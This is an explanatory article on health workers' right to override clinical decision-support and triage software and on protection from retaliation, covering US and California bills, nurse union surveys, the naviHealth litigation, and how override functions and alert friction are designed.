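# The Right to Override Automated Clinical and Triage Decisions, and Protection from Retaliation for Using It

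## Automated clinical decisions and what it means to override one

An override right is a health worker's ability and authority to decide against the output of clinical software, with protection from punishment for doing so. This software, called a clinical decision support system (CDSS), turns patient data into a score, classification or recommendation that somebody uses in caring for the patient. *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists an example from 1971, INTERNIST-1, which searched for diagnoses that fitted a patient's symptoms. The California Labor Federation told the committee that an estimated 65% of US hospitals already use AI tools, most often to predict how inpatients will fare.

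Lawmakers define the term differently. The committee proposed including any automated or generative system whose outputs inform decisions about "the provision, timing, or course of patient care", but excluding calculators. Senator Ed Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, is broader. It covers both models that derive patterns from training data and algorithms that follow written clinical guidelines, so it includes simple points scores as well as neural networks. Either kind of program can put a sick patient in the wrong queue, so the difference matters little to a clinician who disagrees with its output.

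### Four settings

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or, when care is scarce, by who should receive it. In many American emergency departments, a nurse does this on arrival using the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale based on how long each patient can safely wait, according to training material from Texas Tech University's health sciences centre. Level 1 patients need a life-saving intervention at once, and level 2 covers high-risk situations. The rest are stable, and the nurse separates them by how many resources (such as blood tests, scans or a drip) they will probably need: several for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5.

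Software can now recommend a patient's triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three emergency departments in one US health system adopted between 2021 and 2023. It uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a plain-language explanation within seconds, and may assign a different level.

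A good deal hangs on the number. High-acuity patients get immediate evaluation, low-acuity patients often go to a fast track without a bed, and those in the middle typically wait longer. After the three departments adopted the system, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. (Some of the authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.)

Deterioration and sepsis scores are used mostly for patients already in hospital. Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that can shut down organs within hours, so early warning matters. Each score is recalculated throughout the stay from vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations. When it crosses a threshold, a nurse, a doctor or a rapid response team has to decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. Some scores are simple sums. The National Early Warning Score, which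 British hospitals use, assigns points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, among other things, and a total of 7 or more calls for an emergency response. Developers build other scores by training a model on the records of past patients.

In emergency-call and telephone triage, nobody can see the patient. A call handler reads out scripted questions and enters the answers, and the software returns an ambulance priority code or advice, such as to see a doctor within a day. The handler often has no clinical training. On England's NHS 111 line, handlers use such a program and pass some calls to a nurse or paramedic. A clinician's right to override may not cover handlers, because they may hold no licence. The Senate bill, for example, protects only people who are legally licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, or who would normally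 be legally required to be.

Insurers' coverage software is the furthest from the bedside. It takes in diagnosis and procedure codes, extracts from the medical record and the plan's coverage rules, and may produce an approval, a referral for human review, or an estimate, such as the number of days a patient should need in a nursing home. Nurses and doctors employed by the insurer act on this output in prior authorization, when they decide before treatment whether the plan will pay. The treating doctor never uses the program and sees only the resulting decision.

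### What counts as an override

The U.S. Senate bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output". That fits all four settings, though the act looks different in each. A triage nurse enters another number. A ward nurse closes a sepsis alert without calling the doctor, or calls the doctor about a patient whose score is low. On the telephone, a paramedic sends an ambulance although the script ended in a trip to the pharmacy. An insurer's reviewer approves a stay that the software marked for refusal. (A treating doctor who appeals against a refusal has not overridden anything in this sense, because the decision belongs to the insurer.)

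The definition of an override doesn't require the software to be wrong, and there may be no way to tell when the decision is made. But programs can produce misleading results for well-understood reasons. The Assembly committee recounts the case of a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended sending asthmatics home. Asthmatics in the data did die less often of pneumonia, but only because hospitals treat them as high-risk and give them extra care from the start. Another program, from the health care company Optum, rated Black patients as less likely to have bad outcomes than equally ill white patients, because it was designed to predict the cost of care and the health system had historically spent less on Black patients. A clinician who knew about either problem would have had good reason to override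 the program.

More often, clinicians override the software because they have noticed something it never received. Suppose a woman of 58 walks into an emergency department and says she has indigestion. Her vital signs are close to normal, and the triage software rates her level 4. The nurse sees that she is grey and sweating, suspects a heart attack, and judges her level 2. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list include her age, pulse and complaint, but not whether she looks grey.

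If the nurse is right and level 4 stands, the department has under-triaged the patient, meaning it has ranked her as less urgent than she is, and she may sit in the waiting room with a blocked artery. If the software is right and the nurse enters level 2, the department has over-triaged her, and she takes a bed and a doctor's time that somebody else may need more. Nobody at the desk knows whether the nurse or the software is right. The nurse may also notice the patient's grey skin but dismiss it because the screen shows a 4. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

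### The three parts of an override right

The nurse can act on that judgment only if the software has a way to change the 4 to a 2, and it may not. National Nurses United, the American nurses' union, describes CDSS as programs that can "control options for ordering tests", and such a program can also leave out the option a clinician wants.

The nurse also has to be able to make the change without anyone else's permission. MeriTalk reported that Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override a recommendation unless someone else agrees. At night there may be few senior staff to ask, and a patient having a heart attack cannot wait while the nurse finds one. The Senate bill therefore calls for overrides "in a timely manner".

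Finally, an override must not lead to a penalty. National Nurses United asks that its members be free to override "without the threat of discipline or discharge", but employers can also penalize nurses in milder ways. An adverse employment action is any material disadvantage at work, including a worse schedule, a poor review, or dismissal. A non-retaliation protection is a rule that forbids an employer to impose one because of an override. Without that protection, a nurse who has a working override button and full authority to use it can enter level 2 tonight and be given a worse schedule next month because of it.

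The right to override does not let a nurse act outside their scope of practice, meaning the tasks their licence covers. The union and the Senate bill both include this limit in the right.

Staff can have a formal right to override without feeling able to use it. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals. All the hospitals used the same system, which recommends one of four urgency levels, and the nurses could accept, question or override it. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can question decisions and admit errors without punishment. The survey adapted the concept to mean each nurse's sense of being able to challenge the software without fear of blame. Nurses who felt safer thought better of the system. This suggests that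 nurses with the same authority to override can feel quite differently about using it. But the survey measured attitudes only once and did not count overrides, so it cannot show that feeling safer changes what nurses do.

### Moral distress and moral injury

Much of the argument for protecting overrides concerns moral distress, the strain clinicians feel when they know the right action but cannot take it. *Addressing clinician moral distress* (Palmer, Mccullough et al., 2023) divides the obstacles into external ones, such as hierarchy or lack of support, and internal ones, such as self-doubt or fear of repercussions. In the night case, the nurse might leave the woman at level 4 because a supervisor refuses the change, an external obstacle that authority to override would remove. The nurse might also leave her there because of an internal obstacle, the memory of what happened to the last colleague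 who argued. A non-retaliation rule would help with that only if the nurse trusted it.

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. The idea comes from work with combat veterans. Some writers use "moral injury" and "moral distress" interchangeably, but Palmer and colleagues treat distress as a less severe precursor to injury, and as possibly easier to relieve once somebody changes the conditions that cause it. The nurse would have a moral injury if the woman died in the waiting room and, a year later, the nurse still could not stop believing that he or she had betrayed her.

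Moral injury need not follow moral distress. If the nurse was entirely free to enter level 2 but trusted the software and left the 4 in place, nothing prevented the right action, so there was no moral distress that night. The nurse could still carry a moral injury afterwards. An override right offers little protection against that kind of harm and could even deepen it, since the nurse can no longer say that the choice was someone else's.

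### Accountability, liability and blame

When a decision goes badly, people tend to ask who was responsible, a word with at least three meanings. One is accountability, which means having to explain a decision. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* (Ulrich, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability stays with nurses and their colleagues, who must justify their decisions when they differ from an AI recommendation. In the night case, that means noting the grey skin and sweating in the record.

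Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It depends largely on the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the same situation. A hospital or software company can be liable even if its managers never met the patient. Blame is the judgment that somebody is at fault, and colleagues, managers, relatives or the nurse can make it without any procedure.

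Suppose tests show the woman had indigestion. The nurse still has to explain the level 2 rating. No one is liable if the decision harmed no one, but the colleague who had to find the bed may well blame the nurse. If the nurse had followed the software and the woman had died, the hospital might pay the damages while the nurse took the blame. A non-retaliation protection restricts what the employer may do to the nurse. It need not change the duty to explain or the liability for harm, although a badly drafted one might make both harder to enforce.

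### The dispute

Nurses' unions want the law to protect overrides, while hospital and physician associations fear that such protection would weaken accountability and cost too much. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored a state bill, AB 2575, to protect them. Its author, Assemblymember Liz Ortega, describes a "double bind" in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, in which workers can be blamed for following a machine that errs but risk retaliation if they override it. The opposing coalition argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would let staff override "without review or supervision". It also argued that hospitals would risk liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, and that the fixed costs of compliance would fall hardest on the providers with the least money. Ortega replies that nurses would still have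 to meet the standard of care. Both sides say that clinicians should exercise judgment, and they disagree mostly about who may judge them afterwards. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2026 that requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment, but vetoed AB 2575 that month over the question of who judges clinicians, objecting that it would leave the state's Labor Commissioner to decide questions of clinical standards.

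## How clinicians are pressured or penalised for disagreeing with software

A clinician who overrides software may face a disciplinary hearing, but the consequence can also be having to call a busy doctor, having to fill in a form, or getting a low score at the next performance review. Hospitals have reasons for most of these measures, and many are not specifically about overrides. A rule that only permits overrides may therefore change little on the ward.

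### Discipline

National Nurses United (2023) told the White House's science policy office that managers press nurses to follow software "under threat of discipline or even termination". In comments to a federal health research agency, National Nurses United (2021) quoted a nurse whose workplace educator said of pop-up alerts, "Just do what the computer tells you to."

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal in June 2023 about an alert that flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarizes her account. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the program had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count, as infection can. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face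 discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, which exposed him to a risk of infection and could add to his bill, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis disputes this. It told the Journal that the protocol is recommended but not required, and that it does not discipline nurses for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be honest, since a hospital can regard a protocol as optional while its nurses believe it is required. National Nurses United repeats Beebe's version but cites the same newspaper story, so it adds little independent support. Beebe complied, so nobody disciplined her.

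Suppose a hospital disciplined nurses only for overrides that turned out to be mistaken, which is roughly the rule Beebe described. A nurse who was 90% sure that an alert was false would still run a one-in-ten risk of discipline by dismissing it, and no such risk by drawing the blood. A legal protection that covered only correct overrides would leave nurses with this incentive to put patients through needless tests.

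### Sign-off by a superior

When nurses need a doctor's or supervisor's approval to override the software but not to follow it, the software's recommendation tends to stand on a busy shift.

Nurses still have good reason to ask a doctor, who may know something about the patient that they don't. Some decisions, such as cancelling a doctor's order, are also outside a nurse's scope of practice. Even UC Davis, which says that nurses may use their own judgment, tells a nurse who doubts an alert to contact the physician. This becomes difficult when the doctor doesn't answer or a superior agrees with the alert.

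Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years at the hospital, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately and start fluids. Once a supervisor orders what the software recommends, a nurse who refuses is disobeying that supervisor as well as overriding the software. An employer could discipline the nurse for insubordination, and a law that protects only decisions "contrary to output" might not clearly apply.

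### Extra paperwork

Software can make disagreement slower than agreement. National Nurses United describes two ways of doing this. A hard stop, which the user cannot bypass alone, may keep a clinician on one screen until they take the required action or enter an approved response. If their true reason for disagreeing isn't among the approved responses, they have to choose a false one or take the required action. A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can dismiss, but the union says that some soft stops warn that the hospital will report the refusal to management.

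Even without such a warning, refusing recommendations takes time away from other patients or the nurse's break. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and refusing it takes two minutes of typing, a nurse who refuses 15 in a shift loses half an hour. Hospitals have a sound reason to ask for an explanation, because the next nurse can see what happened and engineers can use it to find faulty alerts. But a short free-text note would serve both purposes without making refusal much harder than acceptance.

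### Targets and audit scores

Managers can also judge staff by how closely their work matches the software's output. According to National Nurses United, some hospitals use electronic records to find nurses who visit a patient more often than the patient's computer-generated acuity level (how ill the patient is) seems to justify. Managers then press those nurses to work faster, through "formal discipline or informal coercion". A nurse who thinks a patient is sicker than the score suggests will naturally visit more often. The nurse is disagreeing with the software on clinical grounds, but the visits are not recorded as an override, and the manager sees only inefficiency.

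Doctors face similar pressure from benchmarks. The union's 2021 comments give the example of a doctor whose hospital compares patients' hours in intensive care with an average. The doctor may feel pressure to move out anyone who stays longer, including patients who need the time. The same comments quote the researchers Robert Hamm and Zsolt Nagykaldi, who warned that a payment scheme that doesn't allow for exceptions can punish physicians who put more judgment into their choices.

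Emergency dispatch and telephone triage services usually measure call handlers' performance by protocol compliance. Reviewers commonly listen to a sample of recorded calls and score how closely each handler followed the script. Suppose two handlers each take 100 calls, and the script gives the wrong priority in five of each handler's calls. One handler spots all five errors and departs from the script only on those calls, while the other always follows it. If the audit counts every departure as an error, the first handler scores 95% and the second scores 100%, although the second sent five callers the wrong response. A call centre that rewards high scores would then unintentionally penalise the better handler.

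Strict scoring does protect callers, because a handler who skips the question about breathing may miss a cardiac arrest. A fairer audit would have a clinician decide whether each departure from the script was reasonable, but that takes far longer than checking the call against the script.

A death in California shows how strongly a nurse can feel bound by such a script. According to National Nurses United, citing the same Wall Street Journal story, a patient with a cough, chest pains and fever called a large health system's advice line. The nurse entered the symptoms in a program for coughs, colds and flu, which offered the option to recommend an emergency department or a doctor's visit only if the patient was coughing up at least two teaspoons of visible blood. The nurse arranged a telephone appointment with a doctor several hours later. The patient had pneumonia, with respiratory and kidney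 failure, and died within days. An arbitrator found that the nurse was "pressured by this policy" and had "viewed it as a directive", and ordered the health system to pay $3 million, though the nurse was also held responsible.

This is stronger evidence than Beebe's account because an arbitrator examined the facts. But the nurse in this case followed the software because of the limited menu and the policy behind it, and nothing suggests that her employer had threatened to punish her for doing otherwise.

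### naviHealth and the 1% target

The most specific allegation of an adherence target concerns UnitedHealth Group, an insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the federal health insurance program for older Americans. In May 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The news outlet STAT later reported that UnitedHealth's managers had set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. STAT based this on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

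If the report is right, the target left very little room for judgment. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. An employee who counts in whole days could not add even one day to a forecast shorter than 100 days without missing the target. If managers instead applied the target to an employee's average, the employee could extend one patient's stay but would have to offset most of the extra time by ending other patients' stays early. Either way, an employee with full authority to depart from the forecast could miss the target by using that authority.

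The company denies that the tool decides anything. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that includes naviHealth, who said that the tool is "a guide" to the help a patient may need. Coverage decisions, the spokesperson said, rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. That could be true even if the target existed. A program can influence refusals without issuing them if employees know that managers will compare their decisions with its forecast.

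In November 2023, the families of two dead plan members filed a proposed class action. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the suit alleges that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care that the insurance agreements covered. The plaintiffs are patients and their heirs, not employees, so the court does not have to decide whether anyone at naviHealth was penalised for missing a target. The suit matters here mainly because it could make the company's internal documents public.

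UnitedHealth has resisted handing over those documents. It first asked the court to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, into separate phases. The judge refused, finding that this would cause needless delay. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge granted, in whole or in part, the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company then obtained an extra month, until April 29, because some of the records went back almost nine years.

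By August 17, 2026, the case was still in its pretrial stage and the alleged 1% target was unproven. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. The two sides were also disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a filed-rate defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has accepted. In their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised the defence too late, because it had known for months that they wanted compensation partly for overpaying for their insurance.

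### How many nurses say they cannot override

National Nurses United has run two surveys that give some idea of how common these restrictions are. It began the first in continuing education classes in April 2021, then opened it to anyone online, whether or not they were members. In the results the press reported, 24% of 1,042 registered nurses said they had been prompted to make choices they believed were not in their patients' best interest.

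In its 2023 comments, the union counts only the 795 nurses who answered the relevant questions, 246 of whom reported such a prompt. That is 31% of 795 but 24% of 1,042, so the two sets of figures probably come from the same survey. The table compares the union's figures for all 795 nurses with Becker's Hospital Review's figures for the nurses who had received a bad prompt.

| Could the nurse override? | All who answered (795) | Nurses who reported a bad prompt (about 250) |
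|---|---|---|
| Yes, on their own judgment | 15% | 17% |
| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's approval | 25% | 34% |
| No | 22% | 31% |
| Did not know, or gave another answer | 38% | 18% |

In the second column, the 31% who could not override are 31% of the 24%, or roughly 75 nurses, which is about 7% of everyone surveyed. The first column may be more important, because about a quarter of the 795 nurses did not know whether they were allowed to override, and a nurse who doesn't know is unlikely to find out by trying it in an emergency.

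The survey also covered more than software. The question applied to any "clinical practice guideline, clinical pathway, or electronic or computer-based tool", so a nurse who objected to a printed protocol could have answered yes. It included prompts about staffing as well as treatment. Becker's Hospital Review describes the prompts as coming from AI, which is narrower than the question's wording.

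In the second survey, from January to March 2024, National Nurses United received responses from more than 2,300 nurses and members. The union reported that, at facilities that use devices to capture images and sounds from patients, for example to score pain or assess wounds, 29% could not change assessments that software had generated. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the union's magazine, leaves out that condition, so the figure appears to cover automated reports in general. According to the union's press release, 48% of nurses whose employers use automated reports when nurses take over a patient said that the reports did not match their own assessment. That figure does not show whether the nurses could correct the reports.

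At facilities that use scores to predict complications or a patient's readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the score. A ward nurse who cannot change a low deterioration score can still override it by calling a doctor. But if the hospital also uses the score to decide how many nurses the ward gets or when the patient goes home, the nurse's disagreement may not affect those decisions.

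Neither survey drew a random sample. Nurses who take a union's class or answer its online questionnaire about algorithms may well have stronger complaints than other nurses. In the 2021 survey, 40% of the first 142 nurses to answer the question reported a bad prompt, compared with 31% of the later, larger group, a possible sign of how much the choice of sample affects the results. The union also has a stake in the answers. According to Euronews (2025), it has helped organize more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals to press its demands on AI.

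We cannot tell from these percentages how many American nurses are in this position. The surveys do show that hundreds of nurses believed they could not override a tool or guideline on their own authority, and that belief can stop an override even where the hospital's written policy allows one. We cannot tell from the surveys whether the nurses were right about the policy, or whether their clinical judgment was better than the tool's. The union's account is also not entirely consistent. In its 2023 comments, the union states that nurses "typically have the authority to override" such technology, though they risk discipline if a doctor or supervisor disagrees, but its survey in the same document found that only 15% could do so on their own judgment.

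### Proven retaliation

None of the incidents above is a proven case of retaliation for an override. Beebe and the advice-line nurse followed the software, and the naviHealth plaintiffs are not employees. National Nurses United asserts that employers have disciplined nurses for not complying with software, but it names no nurse, hospital or date. In its one detailed example of discipline, managers used tracking data to accuse a nurse of taking too long a break. In the same comments, answering a question about union organizing, it wrote that it knew of no specific instance of an employer using such technology as part of an adverse employment action.

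One possible explanation is that employers seldom punish reasonable overrides, as UC Davis maintains. Another is that the threat of punishment makes nurses comply, which leaves employers with nothing to punish. Milder penalties would also be hard to prove. A manager who moves a nurse to worse shifts a month after an override can point to staffing needs, and the nurse may never learn whether the override played a part.

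## How an override function is built

An override starts when the triage nurse enters a new triage level on the screen, and that level must then reach the people who will act on it. If any step in between fails, the nurse's right to override doesn't work in practice.

### One override from start to finish

Niagara Health, a hospital group in Ontario, has a tip sheet for nurses on eCTAS, a program that calculates a patient's score on the five-level Canadian triage scale. The nurse enters the patient's complaint, chooses from a list of modifiers (details such as fever or severe pain) and clicks a button to calculate the score, which appears with a dropdown menu. To change the score, the nurse picks another level from the menu, gives a reason when the program asks for one, and clicks "Submit Score". For the woman with indigestion, the nurse would change the score from 4 to 2.

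In this program, the nurse must submit the calculated score before it takes effect. Some other software acts before anyone can object. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software that can read chest X-rays at sites without a trained reader. The screening programme may send a patient home or for more tests before any clinician has looked at the image. Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement for such systems. Override would require staff as well as a button, and health services use this software largely because they are short of staff. A hospital could accidentally create a similar problem if its triage program immediately posted each calculated level to the waiting-room list. A colleague might then take the woman to the fast track while the nurse was still opening the menu.

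The override control also has to be easy to find, and the employer has to let staff use it. ProQA, a program for emergency dispatchers, highlights in green the code that fits the caller's answers and in yellow any higher code the call-taker may choose instead. On other screens, the call-taker has to notice that the arrows on a button have turned yellow. Braunschweiger, who teaches ProQA classes, writes in *Green vs. Yellow* that many dispatch agencies forbid overrides anyway. Braunschweiger typically asks the dispatchers in class whether their agency lets them choose a yellow code, and the answer is "invariably 'no'".

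The function next records the nurse's reason for the override. Nurses who used eTRIAGE, another Canadian program, could give explanations such as "impression of higher acuity" or "pain score not equal to presentation", according to *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*. A program can offer phrases like these as a list of reason codes, which take one click and are easy to count. The list should also cover faults in the software. Southern Health, a health authority in Manitoba, has told nurses to override its triage program to use new modifiers that it doesn't yet contain. They also have to override it to treat 37.5°C as a fever in an elderly patient, as the Canadian guidelines advise, because the program doesn't flag that temperature. If the only code were "nurse's judgment", these overrides would look like differences of opinion in the records, and nobody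 would know to fix the program.

Requiring a reason can also delay a patient who needs urgent care. If the program doesn't change the level until the nurse has typed an explanation, the woman stays at level 4 in the meantime. The program could instead change the level immediately and prompt the nurse for a reason later in the shift.

An override can be lost between programs even after the nurse submits it. At Niagara Health, eCTAS returns the nurse to the main triage form, where the nurse has to confirm that the score has carried over, enter the complaint again and sign. If the score hasn't carried over and the nurse doesn't notice, the patient could be level 2 in eCTAS and have no level, or the wrong one, on the main form.

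Other staff then need to know about the change, since a level 2 doesn't help the woman if the charge nurse never sees it. Ambulance control rooms have the same problem on a larger scale, because one person may be reconsidering a call while another is sending a vehicle to it. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *C2 Segmentation Training* (2025) shows one solution. The call appears on both the dispatchers' and the clinicians' lists, with a column showing whether a review is required, in progress or complete.

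The last part is review. Braunschweiger recommends that call-takers document their reason for each override and that a quality unit review it, with the medical director if necessary. Overrides are easy to find in ProQA because their codes end in zero, as in 10-C-0. But a unit that reviews only overrides will miss call-takers who accepted a code that was too low.

### From advice to hard stops

Software designers can make disagreement easy or hard, and most real systems combine several methods.

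In the simplest design, the software only gives advice. The US triage system that Levin and colleagues studied works this way, and so does the one in the nine Shanghai hospitals. In Shanghai, doctors don't routinely take part in the initial triage decision, as Jiang and colleagues explain, so a nurse who disagrees with the software can override it alone. This is fast, but there is no check for when a nurse clicks the wrong number or ignores a good recommendation.

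Soft stops, which the user can get past alone, vary in firmness. A passive alert needs no reply. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested one that the prescriber had to answer, in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. They wanted a stronger alert because prescribers had responded so little to earlier drug-interaction alerts. The request for a reason in eCTAS is also a soft stop, and it appears only when the nurse disagrees.

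A hard stop suits orders that almost no patient should receive, such as a tenfold overdose, but it also blocks the order for the rare patient who is an exception. Some hospitals have therefore tried intermediate designs. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines drug-interaction alerts that doctors at a Japanese university hospital could override by entering a password.

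A hard stop can also be overridden with a second person's approval. This can catch a mistake before it affects the patient, provided that the second person is also free and willing to disagree with the software. The effect of a slow reply depends on which decision stands in the meantime. If the woman stays at level 4 until a supervisor responds, a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal. If she moves to level 2 while the request is pending, it ties up a bed for a few minutes.

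When an override is reviewed after the fact, it takes effect immediately, so the patient doesn't wait. But the review comes too late to protect her if the nurse was wrong. It can only help later patients, by showing where nurses need training or the software needs repair.

### Easier to raise than to lower

Many triage systems let staff raise a patient's urgency more easily than they can lower it, usually on the grounds that under-triage does more harm than over-triage. Suppose under-triage does 20 times as much harm, and let *p* be the probability that the patient needs the higher level. The expected harm is then 20*p* for choosing the lower level and 1 − *p* for choosing the higher one. The higher level is better when 20*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21, about 5%. A nurse who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a heart attack should therefore raise the patient's level, even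 though most such patients will turn out not to be having one.

The figure of 20 is invented, and the calculation treats the harm of over-triage as fixed, but in a full department that harm grows as more patients are moved up. If every nurse raised every patient with a 5% chance of needing it, the top levels would fill with people who could have waited, and each new one would delay someone in urgent need of care.

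England's 999 ambulance services aim to reach category 2 patients in 18 minutes on average and nine in ten category 3 patients within two hours, so moving a patient from category 2 to category 3 can add a long wait. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the national specification for measuring these responses, allows a service to raise a patient's priority on the judgment of a clinician or control-room manager. The service may do this because the patient has waited too long, even if their condition hasn't changed. It may also automate the increase after a set time. NHS England calls this an "overrule".

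Lowering a patient's category requires reassessing the patient with an approved triage program, and the result has to support the lower category. Until October 2023, call handlers who phoned a patient back could not lower the category at all, but now they can if they use the approved program. A second person doesn't always have to do the reassessment.

The power to overrule belongs to clinicians and managers, not to the call handler who first speaks to the patient. NHS Digital's *How it works* describes the handler's role in NHS Pathways, the question-and-answer program behind the 111 line. The handler follows the questions until the program reaches an endpoint, the call ends early, or a clinician takes over. Only in-house clinicians can open the part of the program used to recheck a handler's assessment. A worried handler can get a patient more urgent help only by persuading someone else.

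NHS England also sets time limits for clinicians who check whether a category 2 patient could safely move to a lower category. The control room may hold a suitable call back from dispatch for up to five minutes while a clinician called a navigator decides whether it is worth checking. If it is, the control room may hold it for another ten minutes so that a clinician can phone the patient. When the 15 minutes run out, the call automatically returns to its original place in the dispatch queue, so patients don't lose priority because clinicians were too busy to phone them.

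The hold can still delay an ambulance, and 15 minutes is most of the 18-minute average response time that services aim for. A service under extreme pressure may extend the two periods to 10 and 30 minutes. The total of 40 minutes equals the target time for reaching nine in ten category 2 patients.

South East Coast Ambulance Service's training slides describe a safer version. Dispatchers must send an ambulance if one is available, even if a clinician hasn't finished checking the call, and the clinician can keep talking to the patient until the crew arrives. The review column changes colour after 5 and 18 minutes, and a call that no navigator has reviewed within 30 minutes reverts to an ordinary category 2 call. The slides date from a national rollout planned for 2023/24, so the service may since have adopted the newer national rules.

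ProQA is stricter than the English rules, because a call-taker can override only to a higher level. In Braunschweiger's example, ProQA puts a caller with a mild headache at the Alpha level. If the caller has a condition in which such headaches quickly lead to unconsciousness, the call-taker can raise the call to the more urgent Charlie level. Braunschweiger thinks such overrides should be rare, given how accurate ProQA's codes have proved.

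Southern Health has a rule between these two for patients whose pain score doesn't fit how they look. A nurse may lower the patient by only one level, for example from 2 to 3, but may raise the patient as far as seems appropriate if life or limb may be at risk. The nurse must document the reason either way. The nurse can do this without a second person, which matters in a small hospital at night, and the one-level limit reduces the harm a mistaken downgrade can do.

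### Experiments on friction

Designers use "friction" to mean any extra effort that software requires of a user. The clearest evidence of how friction affects overrides comes from a randomised trial that Strom's team at the University of Pennsylvania ran from August 2006 to February 2007 and published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both can cause dangerous bleeding.

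The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. When a clinician in the first group tried to order both drugs, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed the combination. The researchers had made certifying "deliberately inconvenient", according to Penn Medicine, and called the design a "nearly hard stop". The control group got the hospitals' usual intervention by a pharmacist.

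The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly-hard-stop group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. Clinicians in the nearly-hard-stop group still went through the inconvenient procedure after 83 of their alerts (43%).

After six months the university's review board stopped the trial. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the stop seemed so certain to work that a control group would be unethical.

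An alert counted as a success whether the clinician avoided a dangerous combination or gave up on a drug the patient needed. If 13.5% of the alerts in the first group would have ended without a reorder anyway, the stop changed the outcome of about 85 alerts. Roughly one treatment was delayed for every 21 outcomes changed. Whether the stop was worth these delays depends on how many serious bleeds it prevented, which a count of reorders doesn't measure.

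The trial is old and concerned a single pair of drugs. Milder alerts have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. The exceptions it singled out were this trial, because of the delays, and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics.

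*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, December 2025), a much larger experiment, simulated psychologists reviewing an AI system's estimates of the severity of patients' depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It started with 276 recorded interviews and ran 10,000 simulated cases under each of 48 combinations of screen design, time pressure and reviewing style, 480,000 in all. The simulated psychologists could accept an estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. Accepting always took one click, but in half of the combinations an override needed an additional confirmation.

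With that additional step, the share of estimates that the simulated psychologists accepted rose by 22.9 percentage points. They raised an estimate at most 8.4% of the time under any design.

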